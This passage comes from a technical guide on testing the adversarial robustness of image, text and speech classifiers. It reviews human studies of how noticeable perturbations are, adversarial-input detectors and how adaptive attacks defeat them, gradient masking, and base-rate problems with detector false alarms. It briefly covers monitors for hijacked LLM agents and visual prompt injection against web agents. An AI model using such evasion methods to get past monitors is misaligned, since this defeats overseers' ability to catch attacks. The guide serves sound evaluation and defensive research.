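| Add a white block of 10 × 10 pixels in a corner | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Change every pixel by 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Few people would notice that the square had moved, but everyone would notice the new block. Both changes alter 100 pixels by 1, so they are the same size under every p-norm, and no choice of p-norm and budget can allow one and exclude the other. The third change would look like faint grain over the whole picture if its direction varied at random from pixel to pixel.

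Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel is subtle to a person but usually large in any p-norm. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, in which slightly rotating and shifting small photographs made a network classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The changes altered at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 numbers, and at least one number by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1, so a search limited to changes with a small norm would never find them.

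Structural similarity, or SSIM, tries to come closer to human judgement by comparing patterns instead of single pixels. For a small window of two images x and y, it is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

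SSIM still handles small movements badly. If a window contains black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting them by one pixel swaps the two colors. The averages stay at 0.5 and the variances at 0.25, but the covariance goes from 0.25 to −0.25, so the score falls from 1 to about −1. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly rotated copy. They also measured a higher SSIM between a portrait and a version with another actor's face (0.95) than between the same portrait and a noisy copy (0.87).

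LPIPS, the best-known learned perceptual distance, passes two images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Such a measure can learn to ignore differences that people ignore. But adversarial inputs exist because networks can respond very differently to images that look the same, so a distance built from a network may have the same weakness it is supposed to help measure.

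*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures that, like LPIPS, score a changed image against its original. TOPIQ was the most consistent, but its correlation with viewers' ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks studied. For now, testers need human ratings to support a claim that people won't notice a change.

### What viewers notice

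Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. They didn't ask whether two images were similar, because images can be similar in many ways. One group saw the originals, a second saw inputs crafted to fool only a network, and a third saw inputs crafted to fool both the network and people. The networks were the hardened ones that Mądry and colleagues had published.

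| Images and norm | Size of change | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, network attacked | Correct labels, network and people attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 norm | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs, 2 norm | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs, ∞ norm | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member redrew each digit in the last column in a photo editor, using as few pixels as possible while watching the network's response. For the photographs, an attack program was designed to lower the SSIM. These results therefore show what a budget permits, and Sharif and colleagues stress that they don't show what published attacks normally produce. The infinity-norm budget of 0.1 was also generous, at about three times the 8/255 that researchers typically use, and it reduced people's accuracy even when the attack was designed to preserve the image's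 appearance. Sharif and colleagues accept that people may be impossible to fool at lower limits, though attacks on the network might then fail too.

People can notice changes much smaller than those that would affect the label. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they spotted those of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that inputs at the usual budget may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

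That conclusion depends on the setting. The participants had seen an example of a heavily altered image, knew what to look for and saw each bird five times. Someone glancing at a single picture for another purpose would surely notice less. An 8/255 change can still suit a tester whose concern is whether people label the image correctly, since most of Sharif and colleagues' participants labelled small photographs correctly after changes three times as large.

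The placement of a change matters as well as its size. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that changes only a patch of the image, choosing its position and contents to make it hard to see. In its user study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared 20 pairs of clean and altered images and could answer that both looked clean. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the new attack and 94.5% of those made with an older method. The sample is small, but the low figure is more impressive because most participants knew about adversarial inputs and saw the original beside the altered copy.

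Fazlija and colleagues ran a larger and more careful study of attacks that have no p-norm limit on the pixels. Such attacks recolour an image or partly redraw it with an image generator, and papers proposing them have often claimed that people can't see the result. Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible within a tolerance Δ if

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a viewer's rating of how real an image looks, x′ is an altered image, x is an image from the original collection, and E is the average. The comparison with the original collection matters because many of its photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and an altered copy should not have to look better than they do.

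The study used the ratings of 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 points and used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference in ratings lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An ordinary significance test can't establish equivalence, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference.

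| Attack | Main change | Images that fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts all colours | 14% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 31% | −1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| NCF | recolours objects and background | 92% | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | alters edges and textures | 45% | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | sharpens edges, deforms background | 8% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
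| ACA | redraws the whole image | 43% | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

None of the attacks came close to the tolerance of 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between an attack's success against the network and how well it escapes notice. However, the rank correlation in their figures between success and the gap in ratings is 0.71, which suggests a trade-off but is far from conclusive with only six attacks. The network had been hardened against small changes, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary network.

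Ratings of the real photographs also fell in the groups that saw AdvPP and ACA images. People who had to look for subtle alterations began to doubt genuine pictures, and they took about 23 minutes to finish the study instead of 18 or 19. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which the same viewers suspect unaltered inputs.

### Changes that influence people too

An attack may also affect what people see without their noticing any change. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial images could mislead people who saw them for a limited time. Sharif and colleagues point out that the changes in that study were larger than usual. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that subtle changes made to mislead networks also influence people's perception.

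Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines give to these images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images, the answer options, the attack and the network's training data. Both papers study whether people agree with a machine's label for a strange image, not whether a hidden change alters a person's own answer.

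A change to an input that affects people's perception undermines the test oracle only if the effect is strong enough to change the label they would agree on. If 95 out of 100 viewers see a cat in the original image and 93 see one in the altered copy, "cat" is still the correct label.

### Does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Gilmer and colleagues question why stealth matters in the first place. They sort attacks by what the attacker must preserve:

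| Category | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | change a given input so that no one can tell it from the original | none that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | change a given input in any way that keeps its content | streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | supply any input that looks or sounds real | fooling a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
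| Content-constrained input | supply any input that carries a certain payload | spam email or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | supply anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side. They want to watch the match for free and will put up with cropped edges or a recording of someone's television screen. A spammer usually writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found none. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, for example because they can continue for longer, but they can still use a visible change if an invisible one fails.

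Gilmer and colleagues also find that the usual examples of attacks don't fit the rules researchers assume. Well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random input and can only make changes with a small norm. But someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since all of them made some errors on ordinary test data.

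To show what this assumption leaves out, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within an infinity-norm budget of 0.3. They altered only background pixels more than two steps from the bright strokes. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, and took a median of only six tries.

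The main argument for small changes is that the seed's label still applies, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, values norms for this reason and considers some better than others at preserving the label. In Goodfellow's example, a handwritten 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in the 2-norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves it 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so a 2-norm budget that allows this noise also allows a 7 to become a 9. In the infinity norm, the noise measures only 0.3 and the two digits are 0.996 apart, so a budget can allow the noise without allowing the 7 to become the 9.

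This is a good reason to use small budgets in tests, whether or not real attackers are subtle, but it holds only if the budget is small enough for the data. At Sharif and colleagues' infinity-norm budget of 0.1, photographs could be altered so that people labelled them correctly only 36% of the time. A tester who kept the original labels for such images would mark the model wrong for giving the same answers as people.

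Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this is convenient but note that it covers only the tiny fraction of possible inputs that lie close to a labelled one. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had hoped that solving this easy problem would help with harder ones. They write that the best solutions so far involve training directly for the chosen norm and do not seem to carry over to other threat models. A small-norm test is therefore a reasonable check of one property, but a security claim also needs tests with the visible changes that a real attacker could use.

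### Text

A reader who has the original text can always find a word that an attacker has replaced, so the attacker can at most hope that the new text has the same meaning and doesn't look odd on its own. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four constraints that an attack may have to respect, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

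- **Meaning:** "a winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one.
- **Overlap:** the new text must share most of its characters with the old one, which heavy misspelling prevents.
- **Non-suspicion:** "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with it.

The constraints that matter depend on the attack. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone sharing an illegal copy of a book can leave visible alterations because readers are happy to have it anyway.

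Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One, TextFooler, turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When judges saw a mixture of real and altered sentences from film reviews, they correctly told which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

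*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports much more favorable results for the method. In its evaluation, people gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. These findings are compatible, because a negative review can stay negative even if its details change completely.

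Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules to require closer synonyms and more similar sentences, with thresholds chosen from people's judgements, and to reject any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average meaning score rose to about 4, and judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack now succeeded on only 5–15% of texts across five datasets, down from 85–95%, because most of its earlier successes had relied on changes that a careful reader would reject.

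Loose rules can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, GeneticAttack's method had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model. An attack success rate for text is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which changes the attack was allowed to make.

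Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a broader study with 378 participants, nine word-replacing attacks and three sets of customer and film reviews. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. They correctly labelled 71.9% of the adversarial texts as positive or negative, compared with 88.8% of the originals. For two of the attacks, accuracy fell to 55.4%, little better than guessing.

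TextFooler's results in this study fit both of the earlier evaluations. People labelled 85.9% of its texts correctly, which isn't significantly different from their accuracy on the originals, but they were suspicious of 61.5% of them. Texts with more changed words aroused more suspicion and were less clear, but people were no worse at labelling them. A tester who only needs the correct label to stay the same can therefore allow more changes than one simulating an attacker who has to deceive human readers.

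Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and told participants that a program might have altered them, so people reading reviews normally may be less suspicious. They also disagree with Morris and colleagues, who prefer to check grammar with an automatic checker because grammar follows rules. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the same checker found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, whereas people reported that the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6%. The checker may be more accurate about grammar, but it is a poor guide to what readers will object to.

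People don't find the task easy either. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that texts altered by hand were about as natural and grammatical as those altered by four automatic attacks. According to a separate group of crowdworkers, only 58% of the hand-altered texts that changed the model's answer kept their original sentiment.

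### Sound

Gilmer and colleagues describe a study that attacked speech recognition with noises that meant nothing to human listeners but that devices interpreted as commands. In a later study, researchers instead altered ordinary recordings so slightly that they remained 99% similar to the originals but still fooled a speech-to-text system.

The nearly unchanged recording has the smaller perturbation, but it isn't necessarily less suspicious. People may ignore a short burst of static in a noisy room, but an altered voicemail or television advertisement would probably attract less attention than the static in a quiet one. However well the attacker has hidden the command, anyone in the room will hear the device if it confirms an unauthorised purchase aloud.

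## Can software detect adversarial inputs?

Nobody looks at most of the inputs to a deployed model, so only software could screen them. A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator can then reject the input or have a person review it. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of natural inputs that do. Making the threshold more sensitive raises both rates.

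Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the ROC-AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen natural one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measures how much a network's internal response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. Testers also use this difference, called surprise, as a coverage score for whole test suites, and *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a toolkit for that purpose. The internal response is a list of the outputs of the network's neurons, called the activation trace and written α(x). Kim and colleagues compare a new trace with the training traces in two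 ways.

The likelihood-based form estimates how common such a trace is among training inputs with the same predicted label. It uses one layer of the network and drops neurons whose output hardly varies. It then places a small bell curve K on each of the n training traces and averages their heights at the new trace:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2, so rarer traces score higher.

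The distance-based form needs two distances. The first, a, runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted label. The second, b, runs from that training trace to the nearest one with any other label. The surprise is their ratio:

DSA(x) = a / b

Suppose the model labels a picture "cat", its trace is 2 units from the nearest cat trace, and that cat trace is 8 units from the nearest trace of another class. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, or 0.25. If the first distance were 6 units, the surprise would be 0.75. Dividing by the second distance means that the same first distance gives a higher surprise where two classes lie close together.

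To test surprise as a detection signal, Kim and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of five attacks, using 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images, and tested it on 9,000 of each. On handwritten digits, the distance-based form had a ROC-AUC of 97–99%. On small photographs, the results varied much more:

| Attack | Distance-based, all neurons | Likelihood-based, deepest layer |
|---|---|---|
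| Single gradient step | 77% | 59% |
| Repeated steps, stopping at the first error | 73% | 53% |
| Repeated steps, fixed number | 72% | almost 100% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 89% | 73% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 93% | 62% |

The second and third attacks differ only in when they stop, but the likelihood-based detector performed close to chance on one and almost perfectly on the other. On digits, the same measure at the deepest layer scored 38% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, because it gave those adversarial images higher likelihoods than the natural ones. The best layer varied with the attack, so a tester can't know which layer to use against a new one.

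Surprise also rises for natural images that are hard to classify. Kim and colleagues found lower accuracy on the more surprising images in the ordinary test data. An alarm may therefore indicate a natural error, which is useful to know about but isn't evidence of an attack. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues called for more study of how surprise relates to adversarial inputs and to natural errors.

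### Changing the model slightly

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, alter the model instead of the input. They make many slightly damaged copies of the network, called mutants, for example by inverting the output of a few randomly chosen neurons. They keep only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. An input's label change rate is the share of mutants that label it differently from the original network.

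With 500 mutants, the average rates were:

| Inputs | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, correctly classified | 4% | 5% |
| Natural, misclassified | 33% | 32% |
| Adversarial, five attacks | 28–59% | 22–48% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attacks stop. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the input just across the boundary between two classes. Altering the network moves the boundary a little, which is often enough to put the input back on its original side.

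Running 500 mutants for every input would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares a label change rate p₁, just below the alarm threshold, with a rate p₀, just above it. If z of the first n mutants change the label, the ratio is

R = p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ

With both error limits set at 5%, the test reports an input as adversarial when R falls to 1/19 and as natural when R rises to 19. For digits, p₁ is 3.97% and p₀ is 4.85%. By this formula, 15 label changes in a row are enough to report an input as adversarial, but reporting it as natural takes about 320 mutants in a row with no label change. Natural inputs therefore usually take longer to check than adversarial ones.

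The most successful kind of mutant detected 96.4% of adversarial digits, using 74 mutants on average, and 90.6% of adversarial photographs, using 86. These figures count misclassified natural images as adversarial. The false-alarm rates were about 10% for natural digits and 26% for natural photographs, partly because the threshold was only just above the average rate for natural inputs. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed attacks.

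### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines how an input's neighbours are spread around it. If data points fill a flat sheet, which has a local dimension of 2, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid block, which has a local dimension of 3, it takes in eight times as many. Natural images should occupy a region of fairly low dimension, and an attack can push an image out of that region in directions in which natural images don't vary.

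With r₁ to rₖ for the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Ma and colleagues computed it at every layer, comparing each input with a batch of only 100 normal images. On small photographs, their detector's ROC-AUC ranged from 82% to almost 100% across five attacks. It did better than two earlier signals on every attack and all three image sets.

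### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Against a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier without being detected. The results above come from attacks that only tried to fool the classifier.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten with attacks designed to take the detector into account. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. On small photographs, the strongest detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large as would be needed without it, but people still couldn't see them.

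One of the ten used the density estimate that Kim and colleagues later extended into likelihood-based surprise. This estimate should be low for adversarial images. But on small photographs, the adversarial image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to evade detection. Detectors may therefore rely on properties of particular attacks rather than of adversarial inputs in general. Ma and colleagues' comparison included a detector that, like Wang and colleagues', detects adversarial inputs by their unstable predictions. After training on the single-step attack, it had a ROC-AUC of 2.65% against an attack that continued well past the boundary.

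Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their own detector, and the attack failed at least 95.7% of the time. They concluded that knowledge of the detector didn't help the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) overturned this a month later by circumventing the signal their detector used. The paper explains that the attack Ma and colleagues adapted has no limit on the size of the change, so it should always succeed eventually, and any failure means the search got stuck. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) adds that the detector was much less effective against an attack called EAD, even when it had been trained on that attack.

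### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection is closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly. The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at a seed, for a budget ε, if it labels the unaltered seed correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it.

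Anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at half the budget. Suppose an attacker moves a seed x by at most ε/2, to x′. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search every input within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always finds an input that the system accepts, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x′. That input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system correctly labels every input it accepts in that range, so the new classifier is also correct.

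Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

The search in the second step would take far too long on a real network for this to be a practical way to build classifiers. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim about a detector at ε should therefore seem as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

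A tester can make this comparison from published figures. The system's robust error is at most the sum of its false-alarm rate, missed-attack rate and ordinary error rate. For one detector for small photographs, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for changes of up to 4 in the 2-norm, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% for changes up to half that size. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any then available.

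This doesn't prove that the 12 results were wrong, but the attacks were probably too weak, since most of the evaluations used no adaptive attacks. When researchers relied on mathematical proofs of robustness instead of attack results, detection and classification matched closely. Proven robust accuracy was 37% for a detector against perturbations of up to 8/255, and 39% for a classifier against perturbations up to half that size.

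The theorem covers systems that evaluate one input at a time, so it doesn't rule out detectors that look for patterns across many inputs. A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop a careless one.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that nobody tries to evade can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also wrongly flags 1% of natural inputs. In a million inputs, it will flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 natural inputs. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

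In general, if π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the same detector, this gives:

| Adversarial share of inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Many published evaluations match the first row. Kim and colleagues tested on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, and so did *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, then at the rates Wang and colleagues measured, about 1 alarm in 1,070 would be real for digits and 1 in 2,870 for photographs.

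The ROC-AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements of detectors that monitor AI agents for signs that an attacker controls them. One detector with a respectable ROC-AUC of 88% produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agents' runs were under attack. If all the harmless runs were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts were real, but only 3.9% were real if the harmless runs were all difficult cases.

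How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large payment than when it blocks a routine call. Since operators rarely know how common attacks are, it recommends reporting the share of alarms that are real for a range of plausible attack rates.

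### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work measures false alarms more carefully. *VoteAlign* (2026) sets its detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and tests it on 100,000 normal images, enough to expect about 100 false alarms. If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 11 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. The attacks in the paper target the image classifier and not the detector, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an adaptive attacker.

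*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) attacks the classifier and detector together and reports the robust accuracy of the whole system at ten false-alarm rates. The lowest rate is 5%, or 500 false alarms per 10,000 natural inputs. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that aim to evade the detector in its final evaluation, because detectors that look reliable against other attacks often fail against these.

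Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it can stop those attacks but cause many more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with two AI agents that browse the web, where some pages showed malicious instructions in pop-ups. Retraining one detector on these pages cut the attack success rate from about 90% to zero for both agents, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

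An attacker may want to cause false alarms, because an operator who can't trust the alarms may start to ignore them. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) altered texts so that the classifier still labelled them correctly but a detector flagged them. False-alarm rates were 40–80% for one detector, 12–69% for a second and 19–52% for a third.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a collection of clean ones, rather than judging each input separately. It measures how widely the network's internal responses vary and how much they shift under slight random noise. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two groups together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. This guarantees that at most 5% of clean batches trigger a false alarm.

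With batches of ten adversarial photographs, USAD detected every batch under an ordinary attack and 82% under an adaptive one. With 20 photographs per batch, it detected almost all of the adaptive attacks. These results are more encouraging than most earlier ones, but they depend on the attacker sending many adversarial inputs close together. When only 10 images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, detection fell to 35% under an ordinary attack. If 100 adversarial inputs were scattered among a million and tested in batches of 50, most affected batches would contain just one. Up to 5% of the roughly 19,900 clean batches could also set off false alarms. A harmless change in the inputs, such as a new camera, might trigger the test too.

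Other detectors examine the sequence of queries, because a black-box attacker usually needs many attempts. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), an adaptive attack still gets past the paper's detector, but only by adding so much noise that it defeats the attack's purpose. The noise defeats that purpose only if the attacker has to go unnoticed, and Gilmer and colleagues found that many real attackers don't have to.

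### What a tester should require

A tester should count a detector as a defence only after attacking it directly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends doing this, checking that the attacks stay within the perturbation budget, and reporting their success rate. If an attack still fails when the tester removes the budget, the attack is probably broken.

The score should cover the classifier and detector together. Tramèr's definition suits this because it counts a rejected natural input as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. The tester can then compare the result with that of the best robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. If the detector scores much better, the tester should try stronger attacks before announcing the result.

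Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a large sample of natural inputs, including unusual ones such as dark or blurred photographs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 natural inputs with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 per image set, which is enough to show that a rate is high but not that it is low enough for settings where attacks are rare. The tester should also find out whether an attacker can set off alarms on purpose, and whether the operator has enough people to check the alarms.

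## What must an adversarial test suite contain?

An adversarial test suite has seven parts: a threat model, seeds, perturbation budgets, attacks, limits on computing or queries, a pass threshold, and a record that lets others repeat the test. For a classifier of photographs, the plan might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | the attacker knows the whole system, wants any wrong label and can change pixels |
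| Seeds | 2,000 labelled photographs from ordinary use, none of them in the training data |
| Budgets | 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, in the infinity norm |
| Attacks | gradient, black-box and transferred attacks, plus one written for this model |
| Limits | enough steps that doubling them breaks no more seeds; 100,000 queries for black-box attacks |
| Pass threshold | robust accuracy above 60% at 4/255 and clean accuracy above 90% |
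| Record | code, model, settings, and the result for every seed and attack |

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for adversarial robustness tests in 2019. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong. Some flaws, such as a missing threat model or an attack that ignores the defence, can invalidate the whole result. Others matter only for certain models, such as those that use randomness. Carlini and colleagues warn against simply ticking the boxes, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' network, failed some items.

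### Threat model, seeds and budgets

The threat model depends on the purpose of the test. Someone testing a spam filter may assume that the attacker can't see inside it, while someone looking for the worst that a driving system could do should assume that nothing is hidden. If the developers rely on a secret, Carlini and colleagues require that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

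The seeds should cover the classes and conditions that matter in use, and there should be enough of them to keep the margin of error small. A robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 seeds and about 1 point with 10,000.

Comparing models at a single budget can mislead. Suppose half of model P's seeds break at a change of 2/255 and the other half only at 16/255, while all of model Q's seeds break at 7/255. At a budget of 4/255, P scores 50% and Q scores 100%. At 8/255, P still scores 50% and Q scores zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds. The curve also helps to catch broken attacks. An infinity-norm budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so if a model still beats random guessing at that budget, the attack is broken.

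### How a weak attack gives a false pass

A model may pass only because the attack was too weak. For example, the two-feature model from the first section has the score 3x₁ − x₂, and at a budget of 0.3 an attacker can change its answer for the seed (1, 2) by moving the input to (0.7, 2.3). Suppose the developers add a step that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before the model computes the score. A very small change to the seed now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero. A gradient attack has no direction to follow, so the model passes, even though (0.7, 2.3) still gives a score of −0.2 and the wrong answer.

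Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides the gradient the attack needs without removing any adversarial inputs. An attacker can get round this by running the rounding step as usual but ignoring it when calculating the gradient. The gradient of the score is then (3, −1) again, and a single step leads to (0.7, 2.3).

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and used it in a review of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack when tested without added adversarial training.

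The seven defences masked their gradients in different ways. Some used steps like rounding, or arithmetic so unstable that the computed gradient was wrong. Some added randomness, so the gradient changed from one calculation to the next and the attacker had to average over many random draws. Others ran calculations so long that the gradient became extremely small or large, and the attacker had to rewrite the problem in variables that avoided them. The two defences without masked gradients, one of them Mądry and colleagues', used adversarial training.

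### Scoring several attacks together

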